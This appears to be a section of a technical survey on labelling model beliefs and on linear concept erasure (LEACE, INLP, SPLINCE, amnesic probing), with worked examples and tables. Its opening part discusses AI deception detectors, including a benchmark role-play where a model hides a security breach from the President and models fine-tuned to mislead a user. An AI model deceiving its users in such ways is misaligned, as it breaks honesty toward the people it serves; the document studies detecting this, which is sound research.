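Another weakness of the filter is that it assumes a belief measured in one conversation holds in another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an example where this looks doubtful. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found Gemini very hard to talk out of this. If the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, "I am Qwen" is an honest answer, but a dataset that treats Gemini's usual answer as its belief would label it a lie.

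Smith and colleagues compared this with MASK, an honesty benchmark. One of its prompts casts the model as an agent who guards a secret facility and hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure and included stage directions about its posture and gaze. MASK labels this reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed any of the scenario. When told after a MASK prompt that it could stop role-playing, the model almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

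Gemini may be trained to obey its system prompt, and its beliefs may never have changed. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. That is some evidence against it, but a model that only follows instructions might also treat "pretend" as permission to stop pretending when asked.

Deception is even harder to label than lying, because it requires an intention to create a false belief in someone else. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be planning to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. An observer would have to vary what the owner believes and watch whether the dog adapts to tell which is true. Smith and colleagues argue that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to a user called Alice has probably learned a similar association rather than a plan to mislead her.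 It may even have learned that Alice's name changes which answer is right.

One way around the problem is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, which are clear when the model states that it means to deceive. But every deception it does not write down gets the label "honest", so a detector trained on these labels may learn to detect stated intent rather than deception. Another way is to implant beliefs in the model, but checking that the implantation worked requires the same interviews and probes that are in question for any other belief.

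### Standards for calling something a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for counting a representation found by a probe as a belief. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy.* What the probe decodes should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Philosophers who study how to interpret an unknown language make a similar assumption, starting with simple questions, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones, such as monetary policy.

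*Coherence.* The decoded beliefs should fit together across negations, combinations such as "A and B", and rewordings.

*Uniformity* means that the same decoding should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. This requirement is practical, because if every subject needed its own probe, nobody could read the model's beliefs about a subject that has no labels.

*Use* means that the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for the rain, it was using the belief.

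Requiring accuracy brings back truth labels, a drawback Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. They considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead, meaning supported by the training text, which would allow for honest mistakes. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. They plan to establish a method on true beliefs and then extend it to false ones. They also accept that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, as the failures on negated statements and the failure of contrast-consistent search had shown.

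Lu's self-judgement direction shows why the other requirements matter. Such a direction could look accurate on ordinary questions, where models are mostly right about their own answers, and it transfers between subjects, which counts towards uniformity. Lu did not intervene on it, so we don't know whether the models *use* it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's steering experiment gives limited evidence about use, because it measures only whether the correct word becomes more or less likely. Use is hard to test in general because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they write opposite things.

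Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model because they consider its behaviour too weak a basis for attributing them. Smith and colleagues instead hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. In their view, an internal representation may be sufficient for belief but is not necessary. A chess program, for example, can often play a certain kind of attack without any component that represents it. If beliefs can work this way, a failed probe does not prove that the model lacks the belief.

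### Whether beliefs hold still long enough to measure

Both approaches require the model to have stable beliefs, and it may not. Smith and colleagues argue that a language model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's. It is also unclear what a model's goals are, which makes its beliefs harder to infer from its actions, and in plain conversation its only actions are further statements. If a model asserts a claim in one context and denies it in another, there may be no fact about whether it believes the claim, and so no correct label for a probe to learn.

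Some experiments support this. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports large shifts in GPT-5's stated beliefs after debate and persuasion, and in Claude Sonnet 4's after reading and research. The models' behaviour did not always change with their stated beliefs. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes a model that stated a fact correctly every time it was asked, until misleading context cut its accuracy to 33.8%.

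Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a belief can be real at one moment without lasting. Philosophers agree much more about how someone's beliefs should fit together at one moment than about how they should relate over time. A model also learns from its prompt, so one would expect some change, as with any believer given new information. This reply is convincing for a model that reads a document and updates, but less so for one that drops a correct answer under pressure from a misleading text.

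Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer an empirical reply. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which condition of a social science experiment had the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the assumed relation is

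logit Pr(yes | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), where logit(z) = log[z / (1 − z)],

so that a model may have its own threshold for each decision but has to draw on the same z every time.

For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could estimate z from the probability answers alone and use it to predict the decisions, or estimate it from the decisions and predict the probability answers. The concordance (a version of AUROC that also covers outputs with more than two values) was 0.8 to 0.95. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable. This difference counts against the idea that instability is built into language models, and suggests that some of the older evidence for it reflects limited ability.

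It answers only part of the objection, because Smolin and Wilder changed the question but kept the facts of each case fixed, and did not add a misleading document or ask the model to play someone else. They also found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons, and they suggest that it is sometimes better to ascribe a belief to one running conversation than to the model as a whole.

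Stability also varies from fact to fact and can be measured. In tests on four models, *Illusions of Confidence?* found that models' answers about a fact were much more resistant to misleading context when the model also answered related questions consistently. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, report that across 26 models, answers that shifted less when the surrounding text changed were more likely to be correct. A researcher could therefore restrict belief labels to the stable facts, but this would leave out the contested ones, which may be the most interesting.

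If a model's beliefs are specific to a conversation, the label should describe what the model believes in that conversation. Lu's design comes close to this, since the model judges its answer in the same conversation where it gave it. This approach is harder to use for lie detection, because a model that is keeping up a lie may well lie again when asked what it believes. As Smith and colleagues point out, the researcher then has to infer its belief from other conversations, where the belief may be different.

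## What concept erasure removes and leaves when the labels are off

An eraser fitted to imperfect labels can leave the intended concept readable, damage other information, or both. LEACE removes only the part of the activations that covaries with the labels, so we can calculate what it leaves and damages.

### What LEACE leaves behind

Suppose a researcher wants to erase a binary concept C and fits LEACE to binary labels Z. LEACE multiplies each activation by a matrix M and adds a constant. The constant has no effect on covariances, so the erased activations r(X) satisfy

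Cov(r(X), Z) = M Cov(X, Z),

Cov(r(X), C) = M Cov(X, C).

The covariance between the erased representation MX and the labels Z is zero by construction. With binary labels, Cov(X, Z) is a single vector, and M maps only that vector and its multiples to zero. The covariance between MX and the concept C is therefore zero only if Cov(X, C) is a multiple of Cov(X, Z). He et al. prove the same condition for covariances within subgroups of the data.

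When label errors are random, erasing the faulty labels with LEACE also erases the concept. The errors only multiply the covariance between the activations and the labels by 1 − r0 − r1, where r0 and r1 are the error rates in the two classes. Mostly wrong labels would reverse a probe, but they still work for erasure because LEACE removes a direction regardless of its sign. The exception is r0 + r1 = 1, when the labels carry no information about the concept and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged.

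In a finite sample the two vectors are only roughly parallel. With balanced classes and 20% of the labels in each class flipped, the squared leftover on new data is about 2.8 times as large as with correct labels, for the same reason that a probe needs 2.8 times as many examples.

Systematic errors add a second term to the covariance, which generally turns it away from the concept's. To see how much of the concept survives, fit one least-squares probe to the labels and another to the concept, both on the original activations, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores. If a linear regression on the original activations explains a share R² of the variance in the concept, a regression on the erased activations explains

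(1 − ρ²) R².

In the example of the 1,000 statements, annotators label each statement by what people believe, B, which agrees with the truth, T, for 800 of them. If the activations are (T, B), their covariance with the labels is proportional to (0.6, 1) and their covariance with truth to (1, 0.6), which are not parallel. Erasing the labels with LEACE turns (T, B) into (T − 0.6B, 0).

| Statements | Number | Original activation | LEACE fitted to belief-based labels | LEACE fitted to correct labels |
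|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, believed | 400 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| True, disbelieved | 100 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (0, −1.6) |
| False, believed | 100 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (0, 1.6) |
| False, disbelieved | 400 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (0, −0.4) |

The researcher meant to erase truth, but the sign of the remaining number still shows whether each statement is true. Because ρ is 0.6, a linear regression still explains 64% of the variance in truth. If the researcher checked the erasure by refitting a logistic probe to the annotators' labels, the probe would output 0.5 for every statement, because the remaining number averages zero in both label groups. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the erasure had worked.

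How strongly the network represents truth makes no difference, because scaling the first coordinate scales the leftover by the same factor. But if the second coordinate is belief plus Gaussian noise, the best linear prediction of the labels relies partly on truth, so LEACE removes more of truth. The share of the variance in truth that a regression can still explain falls from 64% without noise to 41% when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and to 20% when the standard deviation is 2.

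LEACE doesn't fully hide the annotators' labels either. Splitting the leftover number at zero separates true statements from false ones, and this split matches the labels for 80% of the statements because 80% of the labels are correct. LEACE's guarantee allows this, since it concerns convex losses. In each label group, 400 statements lie 0.4 from zero on the side that matches their label, and 100 lie 1.6 from zero on the other side. The total distance is the same on both sides, so logistic regression gains nothing by putting weight on the leftover number.

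In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a two-way classifier trained on guarded activations cannot leak the erased concept. But they define guarding in terms of thresholded predictions, and equal class means don't ensure guarding in that sense. In this example, the output of a perfect truth classifier trained on the erased activations would predict with 80% accuracy what people believe.

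Erasure can also leave a concept readable when the labels are correct but have an alias. In the city sentences, truth lies along a vector u and the property "this city and country match" lies along a vector v. The two properties coincide in plain sentences, so LEACE fitted to those sentences removes the direction u + v. In negated sentences they are opposites, so the means of true and false statements differ by 2(u − v). If u and v are orthogonal and equally long, and the activations otherwise vary equally in all directions, the erasure leaves this difference unchanged, and truth stays as readable in negated sentences as before.

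### Damage to correlated information

The same formula predicts damage to other properties. Any property loses a share ρ² of its linear signal, where ρ now compares the probe for that property with the probe for the labels. If the annotators had labelled all 1,000 statements correctly, LEACE would have removed all of the linear signal about truth, as intended, and 36% of the linear signal about belief (last column of the table).

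The damage from erasure can be small on real data. The *LEACE* paper erases gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, which suggests that it used gender-related information that LEACE had left.

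*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) also found that LEACE left some information about the concept and damaged other information. A measure of how well the other information survived averaged 0.83, where 1 would mean no damage. The paper could not determine whether the remaining information about the concept came from spurious correlations in the data or from a nonlinear representation of the concept.

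Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can do much more damage. The classifiers it trains may use correlated features even when they don't need them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) for a setting that should favour the method, where the concept and the main task have separate coordinates and the concept's coordinates alone are enough to classify every example correctly.

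The proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Logistic regression tends to the same boundary on separable data if trained long enough. The proof starts from the best classifier that uses only the concept's coordinates. If the task coordinates also happen to separate the examples nearest its boundary, tilting the classifier towards the task coordinates by a small angle ε widens the margin by an amount proportional to ε and narrows it by only an amount proportional to ε². The other examples are farther from the boundary, so a small enough tilt always increases the margin overall.

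For example, let the two coordinates be profession and gender. Women have the activations (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 2), men have the negatives of these, (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, −2), and all four are equally common. The sign of the second coordinate classifies gender perfectly, and the average profession coordinate is zero for both genders. But the points nearest the boundary, (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), also differ in profession, so the max-margin direction is proportional to (0.5, 1).

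When INLP removes this direction, the profession coordinate becomes

0.8 × profession − 0.4 × gender.

A classifier that used only the profession coordinate previously ignored gender but now depends on it. A woman and a man who both had a profession coordinate of 0.5 now have coordinates of 0 and 1.2, respectively. LEACE would change these points only along the gender axis, because the difference between the class means has no profession component. Kumar and colleagues prove that further rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing. Each round that removes a new direction also shrinks the activations, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

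To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers did not use it. Ideally, erasing the concept should have no effect on these classifiers. They then applied INLP using datasets in which the task and concept labels agreed on anywhere from 50% of examples (no association) to 99%.

In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to be erased was sentence length. Accuracy on the task eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, even when length and number words were not associated. It fell sooner when the association was stronger.

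With real text, the damage depended more on the association between the concept and the task label. In MultiNLI, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "never". Accuracy fell to chance at every level of association above zero. In two sets of tweets, erasing the author's gender or race left accuracy below 60% on data where that concept was associated with the task label.

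Stopping INLP when task accuracy starts to drop, a common safeguard, doesn't solve the problem. In the artificial dataset with 80% agreement, accuracy dropped at the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. All these experiments kept the task classifier frozen, so they don't show how much a refitted one could recover.

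Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its task while preventing a second classifier from detecting the concept. To measure how much a classifier relies on the concept, they calculated

|1 − A / A*|,

where A is its accuracy on the examples that go against the usual association, and A* is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the concept on the same examples. Adversarial removal lowered this score on MultiNLI, though not to zero, and made no significant improvement on the other three datasets. It also made some classifiers use a concept they had previously ignored.

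An association between the task and concept labels also makes failed removal harder to notice. If the labels agree on 80% of examples, a probe can predict the concept labels with 80% accuracy from task features alone. The probe can therefore have the same accuracy whether or not the representation still contains the concept's features.

### Protecting a second property

If a researcher knows which information should survive, an eraser can protect it explicitly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with a method now known as SPLINCE. With Y as the labels for the information to keep, it requires

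M Cov(X, Z) = 0 and M Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y),

and makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies both. With binary labels, this is possible as long as the two covariance vectors are not parallel.

Suppose a researcher wants to remove popular belief from the 1,000 statements and keep truth, so that B is now the correct label for erasure. SPLINCE turns each activation into

(1, 0.6) × (T − 0.6B) / 0.64.

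SPLINCE restores the covariance with truth to its original value, but the activation still contains only T − 0.6B, as it did after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that two projections removing the same directions lead to the same predictions when a researcher refits a linear classifier without regularisation, provided the best fit is unique. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the classifier is regularised or frozen.

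For the regularised case, Holstege and colleagues erased gender from biographies while protecting information about whether the person was a professor, and erased language from online comments while protecting information about toxicity. SPLINCE's accuracy advantage over LEACE grew as the erased and protected properties became more strongly associated.

For the frozen case, they edited the last layer of three Llama models to remove gender stereotypes about professions ("plumber") and keep factual gender ("waitress"). They then estimated how much the odds of the model writing "he" rather than "she" changed for each one-unit increase in a stereotype score or a factual score. Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of the stereotype score, reducing the factor from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 means no effect. The factors for factual gender were:

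| Model | Original | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept the factor higher than LEACE did in every model, but the factor still rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance with a label evidently doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where it can distort the activations too much.

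The distortion has a geometric cause. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, consider two features with unit directions u and v and cosine similarity c. Suppose a linear map leaves u unchanged and sends v to zero. The vector u − cv has length √(1 − c²), and the map sends it to u, which has length 1. The map must therefore lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − c²).

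This value is 2.3 when the cosine between the two directions is 0.9, and 7.1 when it is 0.99. If the directions are identical or opposite, no linear map can remove one feature and keep the other. Samanta and colleagues tested features with opposite directions in a small network that compresses 16 features into four dimensions. After LEACE, the AUROC for reading the erased feature fell from 0.853 to 0.502, and the mean squared error in reconstructing the opposite feature rose from 0.020 to 0.044.

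Nonlinear erasers also have a limit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if the erased activations contain no information about a concept C, they can contain at most H(X | C) bits of information about the original activations X. H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known.

In the example, the activation (T, B) contains 1.72 bits, of which belief accounts for 1 bit and truth adds 0.72 once belief is known. Perfectly erasing belief can therefore keep at most 0.72 bits. Truth alone is 1 bit here, so no eraser can remove belief perfectly and keep truth intact. After LEACE, the activation still contains all 1.72 bits, because its four values identify the four groups of statements. LEACE protects against linear probes by rearranging this information without removing any of it.

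Newer nonlinear methods try to limit the damage within these bounds. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) restricts each edit to the region of activation space that ordinary inputs occupy. It reports the best nonlinear erasure results so far, based on tests in 119 settings. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses no task labels and tries to preserve everything unrelated to the concept, but acknowledges that a method cannot erase the concept perfectly and preserve the rest perfectly when the two kinds of information are entangled.

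### Erasing within groups

Removing all covariance with a property may be the wrong goal when the property is associated with information we want to keep. After LEACE removes belief from the 1,000 statements, believed and disbelieved statements have the same average. But among the true statements, the believed ones are at 0.4 and the disbelieved ones are at 1.6, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly.

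He and colleagues show that this kind of leakage is unavoidable. Let W be a binary task label, Z a binary attribute to hide and X the erased activations. Write *q* for the share of examples with W = 1. Within each task group, write *c* for the covariance between X and Z, μ for the mean activation and *h* for the share of examples with the attribute. Then

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(h₁ − h₀).

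LEACE makes the left side zero. h₁ and h₀ differ if the task and the attribute are associated, and μ₁ and μ₀ differ if the activations still contain a linear signal about the task. When both conditions hold, the last term is nonzero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero, which means the attribute still covaries with the activations in at least one task group. SPLINCE doesn't avoid this, because it is designed to preserve the difference between μ₁ and μ₀.

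He et al. propose task-conditional LEACE, which removes c₀ and c₁ and keeps the last term. With truth as the task and belief as the attribute, it turns (T, B) into (T, 0.6T). Someone with these activations can still guess what people believe with 80% accuracy, but only because truth predicts belief.

They tested the method on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has already been treated. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The table gives AUROCs for activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

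| What a classifier detects | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE greatly reduced the linear probe's ability to diagnose a collapsed lung, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. The method forces images with and without tubes to have the same average score. Most images with tubes show a collapsed lung, so the tube has to lower the score to make the averages equal, which makes treated patients harder to diagnose. Task-conditional LEACE avoided three quarters of the loss and hid the tube about as well as LEACE did.

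The usual checks did not detect the remaining leakage. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the algebra guarantees. The best attack without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 obtainable from the diagnosis alone, which could suggest that the activations contained no further information about the tube.

Most of the leakage within a diagnosis was nonlinear, though, which the equation above does not describe. To isolate the part it predicts, He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the same activations they would release. The predicted effect appeared in this dataset but was small. Logistic regression detected the tube with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version.

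Another test used 85 pairs of facial attributes from the CelebA photographs, with activations from four image models. After LEACE, the attribute was still detectable within task groups with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, almost as well as before. Task-conditional LEACE helped mainly where the attributes were strongly associated. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the linear probe's loss from comparisons across attribute groups. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

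The method also needs correct labels for both properties, and random errors in the task labels are no longer harmless. If 20% of the truth labels in the example are flipped at random, each group contains some statements that belong in the other, so part of the association between truth and belief appears as covariance within the groups. The method removes this covariance too, leaving a result proportional to T − 0.44B instead of T. That is much closer to ordinary LEACE's T − 0.6B than to the intended result, and belief can again be read perfectly among the true statements. A related problem with the chest X-rays is that only about 100 training images had a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate the direction for that group well.

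### Labels that record facts

Erasure has worked well for properties recorded when the data was collected. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses LEACE to remove a document's source or language from text embeddings, the vectors that search and clustering tools use to compare documents. Without erasure, senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills tend to form separate clusters even when they cover the same subject. The labels come from document metadata, so they are unlikely to contain the systematic errors found in human judgements of truth.

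Fan and colleagues measured success by whether documents on the same subject moved closer together. This is a better test than refitting a probe to the erased labels, because a separate set of labels defines the subject. In one cross-language search task, the share of documents whose counterpart came first in the results rose from 0.18 to 0.83. Clusters of bills and newspaper articles matched their subjects better with all ten embedding models. With MiniLM, a small model, the average share of a cluster that belonged to its main subject rose from 0.35 to 0.51. The edited embeddings also did no worse on a standard set of search tasks not used to fit the eraser.

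Even with correct labels, erasure can damage information correlated with the erased concept. Fan and colleagues' derivation assumes that subject and source are uncorrelated, and they warn that erasure may otherwise distort the representation of the subject. Some of their data, such as the Swiss court summaries, nearly meets this assumption. The summaries are parallel texts in German, French and Italian, so the cases in each language cover much the same subjects. Newspapers and executive orders may differ in both source and subject, and the gains there were less consistent. With one small model, the match between clusters and subjects hardly changed.

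## What erasure experiments can say about the concepts a model uses

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information about a concept, but the network may never use that information. Erasure tests for use by removing the concept from the activations, running the rest of the network on the result, and checking whether the output changes. The outcome depends on what the eraser removed, which depends on the labels used to fit it.

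### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this test and applied it to BERT, which predicts words in a sentence. They conclude that the model was using a property if removing it makes the predictions worse, and that the property contributes little to the predictions if removing it makes little difference.

"Amnesic Probing" used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove each of six grammatical properties from the activations of BERT's last layer, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. It stopped editing when a new classifier's accuracy on the property was within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common label. In the main version, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before editing was 94%.

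Elazar and colleagues added two controls to the test. Deleting anything from an activation may lower accuracy, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. INLP may also delete features that are only correlated with the property, as a word's position is with its grammatical role. To check for this, they attached the correct labels to the edited activations as an extra vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label information is enough to explain the damage.

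| Property removed | Directions deleted | Accuracy after removal | After deleting random directions | After giving the labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
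| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the first four properties at this point but not phrase boundaries, although a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy. They found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance, but with six properties they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

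The pattern of errors is better evidence that a model uses a concept than the size of the drop in accuracy. With the word masked, removing coarse part of speech from BERT's representations cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Deleting random directions instead left accuracy on determiners at 84%. After part of speech was removed, BERT predicted words like "rotate" and "say" in place of words like "and" and "of", as one would expect if it had lost part-of-speech information.

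### How much of the effect comes from the eraser

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 of them leaves little information of any kind. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for three of the properties with erasers that delete far fewer dimensions, at most 45 in the case of LEACE.

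| Property removed | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses them. This reverses the original finding for fine part of speech. INLP happened to need 765 directions this time instead of 585, so the random control also deleted more directions and did much more damage. With LEACE, there is evidence that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are much smaller. The apparent damage from removing grammatical relations falls from 87 percentage points in the original experiment to 7.

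The random control is also easier to pass than it looks, because it matches LEACE in the number of directions deleted but not in how much the activations change. When BERT could not see the word, the activations had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.86 to 0.93 after LEACE and 0.97 to 0.99 after the matching random deletions. LEACE's larger change could explain part of the remaining difference in accuracy.

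A stricter control is a random edit of the same length. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which studies biases in language models that grade text, compares such edits with adding and subtracting a bias direction. At every layer, the random edits shifted the scores by at most a tenth as much as the bias direction did. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) adds a control that refits the direction after shuffling the labels. Neither control can show whether an edit's effect comes from the concept or from a correlate of it, because a random direction, or one fitted to shuffled labels, has no systematic relation to either.

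### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can rebuild what an eraser removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. So if erasing a property from an early layer has little effect, the network may have recovered the property in later layers rather than worked without it.

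In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues use concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. Erasers fitted separately to each layer of the unedited network could fail, since an edit at one layer changes the activations at the next. Concept scrubbing therefore fits a LEACE eraser to the activations entering the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through that layer, and repeats the process with a new eraser for each remaining layer. INLP would do too much damage if used this way, turning the output into gibberish.

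Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech tags from seven language models, fitting the erasers on about 4 million tokens and testing on another 4 million. The table gives the average number of bits each model uses to encode a byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an older eraser that also equalises the class means but does not correct for correlations between features. The last column gives the result for a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

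| Model | Original | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
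| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. They note that using SAL alone would have overestimated the effect, but LEACE may overestimate it too. Three of the scrubbed Pythia models predict text worse than token frequencies alone would, and a predictor that lacked only part-of-speech information should do better than that. Some of the loss must come from other damage, or from activations that the later layers never learned to handle.

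The choice of eraser can change the layer at which a concept seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues edited BERT one layer at a time, LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11 and INLP at layer 6.

### Erasing "truth" with human-belief labels

Grammatical labels are fairly reliable. Suppose instead that a researcher wants to know whether a model uses truth, and people supply the labels. In the 1,000-statement example, LEACE fitted to belief-based labels turns the truth and belief coordinates (T, B) into (T − 0.6B, 0), while LEACE fitted to correct labels gives (0, B − 0.6T).

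Now suppose the rest of the network answers "yes" or "no" according to the sign of one coordinate, either the truth coordinate or the belief coordinate.

| The network answers by | After erasure with belief-based labels | After erasure with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | No answer changes | Every statement gets the same answer |
| Belief | Every statement gets the same answer | No answer changes |

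With belief-based labels, the researcher gets both conclusions backwards.

A change in behaviour after erasure can mislead the researcher. The network that answers by belief falls from 80% to 50% accuracy about truth, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it was using truth. Both standard controls support this conclusion. The first deletes a random direction, which would hardly affect either coordinate in a space with thousands of dimensions. The second gives the labels back, which restores B, so the answers recover. Because those labels come from the same column as the eraser's, the recovery can show that the labels account for the damage but not that truth does. Giving back correct truth labels would not reveal the mistake either, because a retrained layer could combine T with the leftover T − 0.6B to work out B.

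The size of the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much the model uses the concept either. If the researcher projected out the difference of class means instead of using LEACE, accuracy would fall to 0%, because what remains of the second coordinate always has the opposite sign to truth.

The researcher can tell whether the network uses belief or truth by fitting a second erasure to correct labels. The network's answers change only after the first erasure if it uses belief, and only after the second if it uses truth. This test requires correct labels for the 200 statements that people get wrong, since the two sets of labels are otherwise identical.

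This comparison works in the example because it counts answers and ignores confidence. If the network's confidence is proportional to the coordinate it uses, an erasure that leaves every answer unchanged still lowers confidence by 60% where truth and belief agree and raises it by 60% where they conflict. A measure that detects any change in the output probabilities, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Elazar and colleagues report alongside accuracy, would show an effect in all four cells of the table. So even with correct labels, a change in confidence may come from damage to a correlated concept.

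After the erasure, the network that answers by truth gives the same 1,000 answers as before. A logistic probe refitted to the labels seems to confirm the erasure, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the network does not use truth.

The experiment still needs a probe for truth on the erased activations, fitted to labels that the researcher trusts, which can come from easy statements. On the 800 statements where people are right, the sign of the leftover number still indicates whether a statement is true. A probe can't distinguish truth from belief on those statements, but it shows that the erasure left something the network could use. The researcher should also probe later layers, in case the network rebuilt the concept.

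Labels from too narrow a range of statements can cause the same failure. Ying and colleagues used LEACE on Llama 3.3 70B to erase one kind of truth at a time, such as truth by definition. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, but probes retrained on each of the other kinds still classified that kind perfectly. If a researcher erased truth using only definitions and the model still answered history questions correctly, that would be little evidence about whether the model uses truth.

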